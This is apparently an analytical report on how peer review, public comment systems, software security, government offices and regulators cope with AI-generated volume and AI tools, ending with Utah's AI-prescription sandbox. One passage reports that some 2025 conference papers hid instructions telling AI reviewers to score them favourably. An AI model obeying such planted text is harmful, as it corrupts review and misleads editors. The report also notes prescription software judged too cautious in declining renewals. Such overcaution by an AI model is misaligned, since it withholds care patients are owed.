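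reliability of the check × value of telling good work from bad ≥ cost of the check.

Suppose that telling a careful paper from an empty one saves later readers 10 hours. A check with a reliability of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then worth up to 8 hours of a reviewer's time. If polished AI prose lowers the reliability to 0.3, the check is worth only 3 hours, and a reviewer who needs 5 hours should skip it. Cao expects a downward spiral to follow, because careful authors who get no more credit than careless ones will stop taking care. That last step is less certain, since many researchers take care for other reasons.

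In a 2025 study in *Science*, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues analyzed more than two million preprints, which are papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review. Authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. The researchers also found that complex language had become an unreliable guide to a paper's merit.

### Comments on proposed rules

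People could fake public opinion on a huge scale before generative AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received more than 22 million. In 2021 New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake. The broadband industry had paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, many under the names of real people without their consent. A 19-year-old student had submitted more than 7.7 million opposing it, under invented names. The FCC had repealed the rules in December 2017, more than three years before the attorney general reported.

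AI makes fake comments from the public harder to recognise. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 7,000 US state legislators roughly 32,000 emails from fictitious citizens on six issues, including guns, schools and policing. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model much weaker than current ones, wrote the rest. Legislators answered about 17% of the students' emails and 15% of GPT-3's. The similar rates suggest that most offices did not screen out GPT-3's emails, though a reply does not prove that an office believed the email or gave it any weight.

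An agency can check whether public comments are genuine by contacting the people named on them, as one in California did. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, narrowly rejected rules meant to reduce the use of gas furnaces and water heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that opponents had sent more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning. The district's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and some replied that they had not written the comments. It is not known whether the comments changed the vote.

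Sampling is a sensible defence because the work it takes hardly depends on the number of comments. With about 200 replies from a random sample, an agency can estimate the share of false senders to within roughly seven percentage points, whether it has received 20,000 comments or 20 million. However, the estimate may be biased, because people who don't reply may differ from those who do, and invented people can't reply.

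Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, does not require agencies to consider the number of comments. Comments matter legally for the substance of each distinct argument, so a thousand versions of one argument should carry no more weight than one. Someone still has to find the few comments that contain something new.

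That search is getting harder as the number of comments grows. Agencies published an average of 279,000 comments a year on proposed rules between 2008 and 2015 on regulations.gov, the main federal website for comments, and 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025. Marcum and Paine attribute the growth mainly to a few proposals that attracted very large campaigns. AI can't be the main cause, since most of the later period came before ChatGPT.

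Journalists and politicians pay attention to comment totals, and until September 2026 anyone could inflate them without writing anything. A person who attached a file to a comment could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the website added that number to its count. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes the researchers' own test, which raised the count for one proposal from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, when the true figure was just over 164,000. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question about how many people a submission represented about two months after the researchers publicised the flaw.

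Broader changes are taking longer. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, sought consultants in April 2026 for a project on processing public comments, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). The conference was still asking for information in October. A representative survey would better show officials how many people support a rule, because people who volunteer comments have never been a fair sample of the public.

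### Papers and their reviewers

Text that is easy to produce affects both the papers submitted for peer review and the reviews themselves. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, received about 7,000 papers for 2024, 12,000 for 2025 and nearly 20,000 for 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI-detection software, flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews for 2026, or nearly 16,000, as entirely AI-generated.

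The figure is an estimate, because nobody knows who wrote each review. Naito (2026) cites a test in *Flow-by-Flow* in which widely used detectors wrongly flagged more than half of essays by non-native English writers. But even if the true figure were half of Pangram's estimate, thousands of authors would have received a machine-written review. A detailed review used to be evidence that an expert had read the paper. An editor gains little from a reviewer who merely passes on a chatbot's opinion, since the editor could have asked the chatbot. Authors can also exploit AI reviewing. At another AI conference in 2025, some papers contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give favourable scores.

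Human reviewers miss problems too. Cao cites an examination of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions that found fabricated citations in at least 50. Each of those papers had already been through three to five expert reviews. Volunteer reviewers don't have time to check every reference in every paper, even though each check is easy.

Overloaded reviewers may keep up with their work but judge it less well. Naito describes research on patent examiners who had fewer hours for each application after they were promoted. They searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. In December 2025 Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

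### Rationing submissions

arXiv is the main website for preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science. Volunteer moderators check that papers meet basic standards, but they do not peer-review them. In her announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Moderators used to restrict the few people who submitted far more papers than anyone could plausibly write. AI has made it unclear what that number is.

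arXiv tightened its rules in three steps. In October 2025 its computer science section began to require that review articles and position papers, which are easy to generate because they need no new results, pass peer review elsewhere first. The Decoder notes that ordinary research papers were unaffected. In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) gives examples of the evidence required, such as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Then, on 1 October, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once.

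arXiv's suspensions punish carelessness but leave authors free to use AI. They give authors a reason to do some of the checking that moderators and readers would otherwise have to do. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The rule will also catch fewer careless submissions as models make fewer obvious mistakes.

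The monthly limit had no visible effect at first. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October, 4% more than in September. Submissions had been growing by almost 3% a month for two years, and October has an extra day, so about the same increase would have been expected without the limit. One explanation is that the limit applies only to whoever submits the paper, so large teams can take turns, as the science blogger telescoper (2026) predicted.

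Limiting submissions per person could still be a better long-term response than recruiting moderators. Naito defines the load on reviewers as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes. If that load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. arXiv's submissions have been doubling every two years, so at that rate doubling its moderators would postpone overload by two years. Slowing the growth helps more, because cutting the rate from 30% to 14% doubles the time left before overload. But a limit per person slows growth only if the number of people submitting stays fairly stable, and AI also makes it easier for newcomers to write papers.

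The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is now setting the pace of science by how much time its volunteers have. Researchers who use AI to run analyses overnight may have more good papers than the limit of two a month allows, and rejected submissions count towards that limit. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools, but the same limit applies to productive laboratories and careless spammers.

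### Asking authors to explain themselves

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to replace the lost signal by requiring a video of 20 to 30 minutes for each paper submitted for 2027. At least one author must appear in the video and explain the paper. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides but must give the talk themselves. STOC treats papers without a video as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

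The STOC committee also limited each author to five papers, ended anonymous submission and made every paper public. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. In explaining the rules, the committee said it expects more mediocre papers, but it is also concerned because it expects people to use AI to solve important problems they don't understand. A correct and important proof is no longer good evidence that its author could answer questions about it at a conference.

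In November 2026 the public list showed 1,665 submissions to STOC 2027. The committee had forecast 1,200 to 1,600, after similar conferences had grown by 50% and 66%. It said the 2025 and 2026 editions "had ~800 submissions", which must mean 800 each for the forecast to fit that growth. Submissions therefore roughly doubled and exceeded the forecast despite the new rules, although the list dates from before the video deadline and some authors may since have dropped out. ICLR has grown even faster, to 60,000 submissions for 2027, and would need more than 225,000 reviews to match the previous year's number per paper.

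The limit of five probably affects few authors, so the video is the more promising measure. Someone who merely asked a chatbot for a proof will find it hard to discuss the proof sensibly for 25 minutes, although a determined person could learn an AI-written script. Watching all the videos would take nearly 700 hours, or 7 hours for each of the committee's 99 members. Reviewers don't have to watch them, so the requirement has to work largely by deterring authors who think a reviewer might.

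The new rules also put some honest authors at a disadvantage. Nervous speakers and people who are less fluent in English may give worse talks about equally good papers. Authors from little-known universities lose the protection of anonymity just when reviewers are busiest, and Naito warns that overloaded reviewers may judge work by the author's affiliation or reputation. STOC lets authors ask the chair for exceptions, but this helps only those who know what to ask for and are willing to ask.

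### Reports of software flaws

Software maintainers act as expert reviewers when they decide whether a reported security flaw is real. curl, a widely used program for transferring data, paid rewards for valid reports. Cao reports that about 20% of submissions in 2025 were AI-generated and that the share of all reports that were valid fell to roughly 5%, so maintainers had to read about 20 reports to find one real flaw. curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped the payments in January 2026, which removed the incentive for false reports but also the reward for careful researchers.

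The technology site Clubic reported that more than 100,000 software flaws had entered public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. These are recorded flaws, unlike the baseless claims sent to the curl project, so better filtering would not remove the work of handling them. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of them, but the number exploited has doubled along with the total.

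Repairs of software flaws have not kept up with AI's discovery of them. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI had found. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, only about 4% of the total, and 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Some of those others may be recent, or fixed but not yet marked.

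Maintainers have one advantage over journal editors and officials: a computer can often test the claims they receive. A maintainer can ask for a short program that triggers the flaw and run it before reading the report. The result helps them judge the report without asking who wrote it or how long it took. Ma similarly proposes that scientific authors list each claim with its evidence and assumptions so that reviewers can check each one separately. But most claims in papers, and nearly all in public consultations, can't be tested by running a program.

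### How quickly the rules changed

| Body | Change | Speed | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Stopped people inflating comment counts | About 2 months after researchers publicised the flaw | Hardly anyone |
| SocArXiv | Paused papers about AI, then adopted an AI policy | About 3.5 months | Authors of sound papers about AI |
| STOC | Video, named authors and a limit of five papers | One annual cycle | Weak speakers and little-known authors |
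| arXiv | Two submissions a month | In force on the day of the announcement | Productive researchers |
| Administrative Conference | Advice on processing comments | Unfinished 7 months after the project began | Not yet known |

A small organisation can gain time to adapt by temporarily limiting what it accepts. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators while a committee wrote a policy, according to its director (Cohen, 2026).

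STOC changed its rules between one edition and the next. Its committee voted on them after long debate, and only one other body had to approve them. The committee calls the rules experiments, and before the next edition it can drop any that fail. Other conferences can wait for the results. FOCS, the other leading conference in the field, is surveying researchers on how it should change its own reviewing for 2027 (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026). The survey closes on 4 January.

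These organisations could act quickly partly because nobody has a legal right to publish with them. American agencies generally have to let the public comment on proposed rules, so they can't simply limit each person to two comments a month or reject an objection because the person who sent it explains it badly on video.

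## Does AI make public institutions more capable or weaken them?

AI has saved officials some time, especially on writing and summarising, but there is little evidence yet that it helps public institutions make faster or better decisions. Its clearest success is in hurricane forecasting, where forecasters can soon check predictions against the actual weather. Two American law professors argue that AI will destroy public institutions even when it works as intended, because it erodes the expertise and human judgement they depend on.

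### Where AI could save time

In the voice-clone example, the regulator took 14 months to notice a pattern that was already in the banks' complaint records. Software that grouped similar complaints every week might have found it by month 4. Faster drafting would help less. If writing the rule took three of the next 18 months and AI halved that, adopting the rule would still take 16.5 months, because officials spent most of the time consulting people and getting them to agree. Once the rule was in force, AI could help staff answer questions and process cases.

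Governments have measured AI's effect on office work much more often than its effect on any of these stages. The largest British trials tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial in which 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies had licences for the last three months of 2024. In a survey near the end, 7,115 of them reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

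That figure probably overstates the saving per licence. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, but about a fifth of all licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If the inactive holders saved nothing, the average across all licences would be nearer 21 minutes. The trial also had no comparison group.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 non-users, adjusting for differences such as job and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. However, users had volunteered for licences or been nominated by colleagues, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), allocated 3,000 licences at random, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. After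 adjusting for uneven use and for who answered the survey, HMRC estimated a saving of about an hour a week, or 12 minutes a day.

| Trial | Licences | Comparison | Reported saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 | None | 26 minutes |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | Non-users, with statistical adjustment | 19 minutes |
| HMRC | 3,000 | Random allocation | About 12 minutes |

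The studies with better methods found smaller time savings, although the staff and their work also differed. All three rely on people's own estimates of the time they saved. So does a trial of AI coding assistants in which more than 1,000 government technologists reported saving 56 minutes a day (Markson (2025), in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*). Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging how much time they save.

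The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) asked 1,000 licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and about a third did. It counted time as lost if someone didn't use Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot. This reduced the saving from drafting a document only slightly, from 1.5 hours to 1.3. But the saving from editing fell from 1.7 hours to 0.4, and making images went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour.

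The researchers also gave users and non-users the same tasks. Users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with more than 41 for non-users, and their summaries were more accurate. In Excel, users were slower and less accurate, although the diaries had recorded time savings on data analysis. Only 11 people took part, so differences in skill could explain these results.

The department found no robust evidence that the time saved led to higher productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. The department collected little data on productivity, so these findings are only weak evidence against a gain. Some staff spent the extra time on more strategic work, and others went to training sessions or took a lunchtime walk.

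### Sorting responses and processing cases

Consult, a tool built by the British government's AI team, finds recurring themes in consultation responses and matches each response to them. In 2025 the government said that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and that experts had then spent 22 hours checking the results. The checking time comes to about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. Reading only some of the responses is a bigger problem for finding rare but important arguments than for counting common complaints. An official who reads only the themes may miss an engineer's explanation of why a proposed rule won't work.

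There is less evidence on AI in casework. The Department for Work and Pensions gave no licences to frontline staff, such as those in job centres, so we can learn little from its results about deciding claims. An older automated system, which did not use modern AI, shows what can go wrong. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that could accuse claimants of fraud without an official reviewing the case. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these automatic findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. The software processed cases quickly, and the agency relied on it for almost two years.

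### Why hurricane forecasting was easier

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Its forecasters compare the AI models' predictions with those of older physics-based models, then decide on the official forecast. The news agency AFP reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's model predicts storms three days ahead about as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead, and that the center ranks it among its best tools. An extra day gives officials more time to evacuate people.

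The center could judge the model quickly because it issues a forecast every six hours and soon learns where the storm went. A dozen week-long storms produce 336 forecasts. Forecasters can also run a new model alongside the old ones for as long as they like before relying on it.

A benefits office gets much slower and less complete feedback. If it wrongly refuses a claim, it may learn of the mistake only when the claimant appeals, and cases in the Duisburg social court took more than 13 months on average in 2025. Many people never appeal, so the office may count its decisions against them as correct. A refusal can also change what happens next, for example by leaving the claimant in debt, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. Feedback on a draft law is worse still, because legislators pass it once, its effects may take years to appear, and people disagree about which effects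 are good.

Forecasters can also rely on an AI model without knowing how it reached its prediction, if its past predictions have been accurate. But a claimant who loses a benefit usually has a right to know why, and they couldn't tell from even an excellent overall record whether the office had misread the amount of their rent.

Human control can make forecasts less accurate, even at the Hurricane Center. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in September 2026 that DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts that season, by up to 30% at five days ahead, based on data through September 6. Forecasters may therefore need to defer to the model more often. They would still have to explain the danger to the public and watch for storms unlike those in the model's training data.

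### The argument that AI destroys institutions

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, are far more pessimistic. They are law professors at Boston University, and by "institutions" they mean the shared norms of a field such as law or journalism, which organisations such as courts and newspapers put into practice. Their argument has six steps:

1. Institutions survive and adapt because people in them pass on expertise, question decisions and share a purpose.
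2. AI erodes expertise.
3. AI short-circuits decisions.
4. AI isolates people from one another.
5. These effects follow from how AI systems work, so they occur even when nobody misuses them.
6. Institutions will therefore decay as they use more AI.

Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI creates a dilemma for expertise, because people practise less and pass on less of what they know when it is right, but have to find and repair its mistakes when it is wrong. They cite a survey in which office workers reported making less mental effort when they used AI, but such a survey can't show that anyone lost a skill. A 2025 study of Polish doctors provides more direct evidence. After their clinics introduced AI for some colonoscopies, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was not randomised, so other changes, such as heavier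 workloads, may have contributed.

Hartzog and Silbey also claim that AI can only look backwards, because it depends on existing knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026. They make a narrower, sounder point that institutions still need people to gather new facts about the world, such as the satellite and aircraft observations that a hurricane model needs.

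They argue that using AI to make decisions removes the moments when an official might stop to think or a colleague might object. They also argue that it passes moral choices to software developers and makes it unclear who is accountable. One of their concerns is the use of AI by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up in 2025 to cut federal spending. ProPublica reported that a DOGE engineer had used AI to pick out contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs for possible cancellation. The tool read only the opening pages of each contract and sometimes got the contract's value badly wrong.

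They argue that AI isolates people, because those who grow used to personalised machines lose the habit of dealing with others, and with it their respect for shared rules. In a review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Horwitz calls this probably the hardest of the three charges to dispute. Some users of AI companion apps show signs of loneliness, but this does not show that courts or ministries are losing their sense of purpose. In a small counterexample from the Copilot trials, a Department for Business and Trade official with a hearing disability said that meeting summaries made it easier to contribute, where before they might have sat quietly for fear of having missed the point.

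### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. According to the abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he objects that they never say what they are comparing AI with. They seem to have in mind ideal institutions, with open debate and a shared purpose, but real courts and universities often fall short of this. Perlman accepts that they acknowledge this, but wants them to consider where AI might reduce these failings.

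Whether AI seems like an improvement depends on what it is compared with. A chatbot's legal advice may be much worse than a good lawyer's but better than none for someone who can't afford a lawyer. Similarly, if German job centres already make enough mistakes for many objections to succeed, a tool that prevented some of those mistakes could make the offices more trustworthy.

Perlman's objection is weaker when the damage is slow. A benefits office might make better decisions for five years while its new staff never learn to assess a claim without AI. It would look better than today's office until the software failed or the law changed. Horwitz sees a disagreement about method. Perlman wants to weigh costs against benefits for each use, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as calling for precaution because the loss would be catastrophic and hard to reverse. Horwitz adds that trust in institutions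 and respect for their hierarchies were declining well before generative AI, so AI may be speeding up a decay it did not start.

### AI itself or careless use?

Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, summarises Hartzog and Silbey's view that AI does most of this damage when it works as intended. The evidence for this is stronger for the loss of expertise than for the other two charges. Someone who stops doing a task gets less practice at it, however good the software is. But this is true of all automation, and managers can limit the loss by making trainees do some work without the software.

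The objection about decisions mostly concerns how organisations use AI. Michigan's agency chose to let software accuse people without review, while the Hurricane Center left the forecast to its staff. The DOGE engineer could have given the tool whole contracts and asked hospital managers what each contract was for. AI makes it harder to trace who is responsible for a decision, because even a model's developers can't fully explain its output. But an agency can still require a named official to give reasons for each decision.

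Hartzog and Silbey reasonably reply that careless use is predictable. People under pressure to save money or finish quickly take shortcuts, and it is unrealistic to expect them to resist forever. The Copilot trials offer some support for this. Some users at the Department for Business and Trade admitted they didn't check every output, and 22% of those who kept diaries noticed Copilot presenting false information as fact. A safeguard that depends on tired officials reading carefully is therefore weak, even if the written policy is excellent.

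This reply makes a strong case for rules on how agencies use AI, but it doesn't show that AI is incompatible with institutions. Hartzog and Silbey's remedies also seem to allow that the two can be compatible. *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026) discusses the tension between Hartzog and Silbey's sweeping diagnosis and their more modest proposals, and the case for tools designed for a particular institution. If a well-designed tool can help a court, the harm can't come from AI's nature alone.

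The charge that AI isolates people has the least to do with AI inside public institutions, because it is mainly about consumer products. A ministry could ban AI from its own offices without changing how citizens use it at home.

### The public adopts first

People can use a new chatbot to deal with the government on the day it comes out. Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini are for this kind of help. To use AI itself, a government agency has to buy software through a procurement process, protect personal data, train staff and make sure its decisions would survive an appeal.

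The British government has been developing its own chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, since 2023. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes careful tests in which the team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions, asked 144 people about different answer speeds and watched 12 people use the tool. The team concluded that the chatbot saved users time, though only 45 people answered the survey on usefulness and satisfaction. In March 2026, 40 months after ChatGPT's launch, GOV.UK Chat was still not open to the general public, though people with questions about tax or benefits could already ask a commercial chatbot that the government had not tested.

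Agencies are quicker to adopt general office tools. HMRC bought 32,000 Copilot licences and planned to have 50,000 in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*. Staff had to complete 90 minutes of training first. Copilot helps officials write emails and find documents, but the licences don't authorise it to decide tax bills.

The law often forbids public institutions from letting AI make decisions alone. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that seriously affects them, though it allows exceptions. German law allows fully automated administrative decisions only if a statute permits them and they involve no discretion. A job centre can therefore use AI to summarise a file, but an official must still decide whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment.

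Some of this slowness is worth keeping, because a faulty system at an agency can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, as in Michigan, whereas a claimant who relies on a bad chatbot mostly harms their own case. Other delays protect nobody. Schmitz and colleagues report that it is often unclear whether a particular use of AI is lawful, which can stop agencies from preparing. In the HMRC trial, 46% of people who didn't use Copilot cited security and privacy worries. Clear guidance could deal with both problems without weakening anyone's right to a fair decision.

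An agency that adopts AI quickly may still not shorten its queues, because easier services attract more requests. When Boston introduced an app for reporting problems such as potholes, reports rose by 33%. This can be good, since the city learns about more potholes, but it looks like failure if officials measure only the backlog.

### What would show a net gain or loss

Time saved on each case is a poor measure of capability because it leaves out the harm and extra work that mistakes cause. Suppose a benefits office decides 200 claims a day, and AI cuts the average time per claim from 22.5 minutes to 15. The office saves 25 hours of work a day. But if the share of claims it wrongly refuses rises from 10% to 15%, ten more people a day lose money they are owed. If each mistake takes two and a half hours to correct on appeal, correcting those ten takes all 25 hours saved.

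If only half of those ten people appeal, the office still appears to save 12.5 hours a day, but the other five bear the consequences. Because appeal statistics miss people who don't appeal, the office would also need experienced staff to re-examine a random sample of all its decisions, without knowing which ones involved AI.

A convincing trial would introduce AI in randomly chosen offices and compare them with the rest. If claimants in the AI offices, including those who never appealed, got correct decisions sooner, and staff could still assess claims well without the software, that would be good evidence of a net gain. If decisions came faster but errors rose, or staff lost the ability to spot them, that would support Hartzog and Silbey's argument. HMRC has shown that a government can allocate AI tools at random, but its trial measured only the time people said they had saved.

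Evaluation is difficult because skills may take years to fade, while developers replace their models within months. The Department for Work and Pensions published its evaluation ten months after its trial ended, by which time much better models were available. A benefits office could address this problem by auditing a random sample of decisions every month, whichever model it was using. The Hurricane Center already does something similar by comparing its forecasts with what storms did, which lets it see whether a new model is an improvement.

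## Can rules be written so that they adapt as the technology changes?

Legislators can write rules that change without a new law, and a few American rules of this kind have worked for decades. They are rare because someone has to keep gathering evidence and someone with authority has to act on it. The most detailed AI example so far is a small one in Utah, where software prescribes acne treatments under medical supervision that loosens as evidence of safety accumulates.

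### Ways to build change into a rule

An outcome-based duty specifies the result and leaves the method open. In the voice-clone example, the regulator told banks to call customers back on a known number. It could instead have required them to confirm, by any reliable means, that a transfer wasn't the result of fraud. If criminals learned to defeat call-backs, the banks would have to find another method, but the regulator wouldn't have to amend the rule. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) favours open-ended standards because detailed rules cannot cover every contingency.

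Legislators can also let an agency update technical details. According to the same paper, the EU's AI Act will probably be hard to amend as a whole, but officials can change some key provisions through secondary legislation, and standards and the code of practice can change separately.

A trigger tied to measured capabilities sets in advance what will happen when a test gives a certain result. Suppose the banking regulator had already decided that call-backs would become compulsory 12 months after it confirmed that criminals were using cloned voices. If it still took 14 months to confirm this, the rule would have applied from month 26 instead of month 44. Under the earlier assumptions, total losses would have been £169 million instead of £484 million. However, a trigger works only as well as the measure it uses. Compute thresholds are also triggers, and they become outdated because they measure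 the computing power used to train a model rather than what the model can do.

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) recommend several provisions that govern when a rule starts, ends or is reviewed. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, so its supporters have to show that it works. The three-year limit on preemption in the Great American AI Act is one example. A sunrise clause delays a rule until the government is ready, for instance until it has hired people who can assess what companies submit. The European Commission wanted something similar for the EU's high-risk rules. A scheduled review makes officials check whether a rule has reduced the harm it was aimed at.

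| Design | Lag it mainly shortens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based duty | Decision | Regulators or courts that can judge results |
| Agency power to update details | Decision | Expert staff |
| Capability trigger | Decision, and implementation if companies prepare early | A test of the danger itself |
| Scheduled review | Recognition | Money for research, and a way to force the review |
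| Regulatory sandbox | Recognition | Honest data about failures |
| Licensed private evaluators | Recognition and decision | Public checks on the evaluators |
| Sunset clause | None, but it limits how long a bad rule lasts | A legislature that can renew good rules |
| Sunrise clause | None, and it may lengthen implementation | A clear test of readiness |

### Utah's acne pilot

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under relaxed rules while the regulator gathers evidence. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can relax a state rule for one company if the agency responsible for that rule agrees. The first clinical use it authorised was software that renews existing prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (July 2026) reported that Utah had waived its own requirements for that programme and that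 the federal Food and Drug Administration had signalled it would not intervene.

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health went further and began offering new prescriptions. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the software produces a treatment plan. It can prescribe only low-risk skin treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer certain patients, including anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the program's stages.

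| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None given |

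To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the software must not have missed any "hard stop", such as the rule against treating pregnant patients. Nolla announced the pilot on 5 October, so the third stage can't begin before 28 December.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months, and the state can extend it twice, by a year each time. Nolla's terms of service may not disclaim liability for harm caused by the software's output, so the waiver leaves patients free to sue. The company must also have insurance that explicitly covers AI's clinical risks, or insure itself.

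The agreement target is a fairly good test of ordinary competence. Suppose the state judges the software on 100 prescriptions and physicians must agree with at least 95. If physicians would agree with only 90% of the software's prescriptions in the long run, it has about a 6% chance of passing. The safety target is a much weaker test. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such harm would be 90% among the first 100 patients and 61% among the first 500.

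Results also depend on how officials count agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives five months of data from an earlier pilot run by the company Doctronic. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals its software recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them approved. The 97% figure would meet Nolla's 95% target, but the 91% figure would not. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

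### What would tighten the rule

If there is a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure, Nolla must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back at once to approving every prescription. Less dramatic evidence should also tighten supervision. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* asks applicants how they would return to an earlier phase if performance declined, but the office's public guidance gives a numerical threshold only for loosening supervision. The obvious threshold for tightening it would be agreement below 95% in the monthly sample.

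The checks should also restart whenever the software changes. Physicians thought Doctronic's system had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and its co-founder said the company could tune it to approve more. That may well be sensible, but the 91% figure comes from before any tuning.

Looser supervision produces less evidence, which is the harder problem. Suppose the acne software writes 200 prescriptions in a month and four are wrong. In the first stage, physicians see all four. In the third, they check 20 prescriptions and have about a 65% chance of missing all four. If the errors continued at that rate, physicians would probably find one within two months. Until then, the state depends on patients to report side effects, and a patient with irritated skin may stop using the cream without reporting it.

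Utah has already tightened one agreement. Doctronic could originally seek to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own. Ten groups would need 2,500 prescriptions before all of them could advance. The office also removed two drugs from the approved list.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which they said they had heard about only after it started. Officials refused a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a reasonable answer for the first phase, but it won't apply to later ones. The board only advises, although it now has a working group that reviews proposals.

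### Licensed private evaluators

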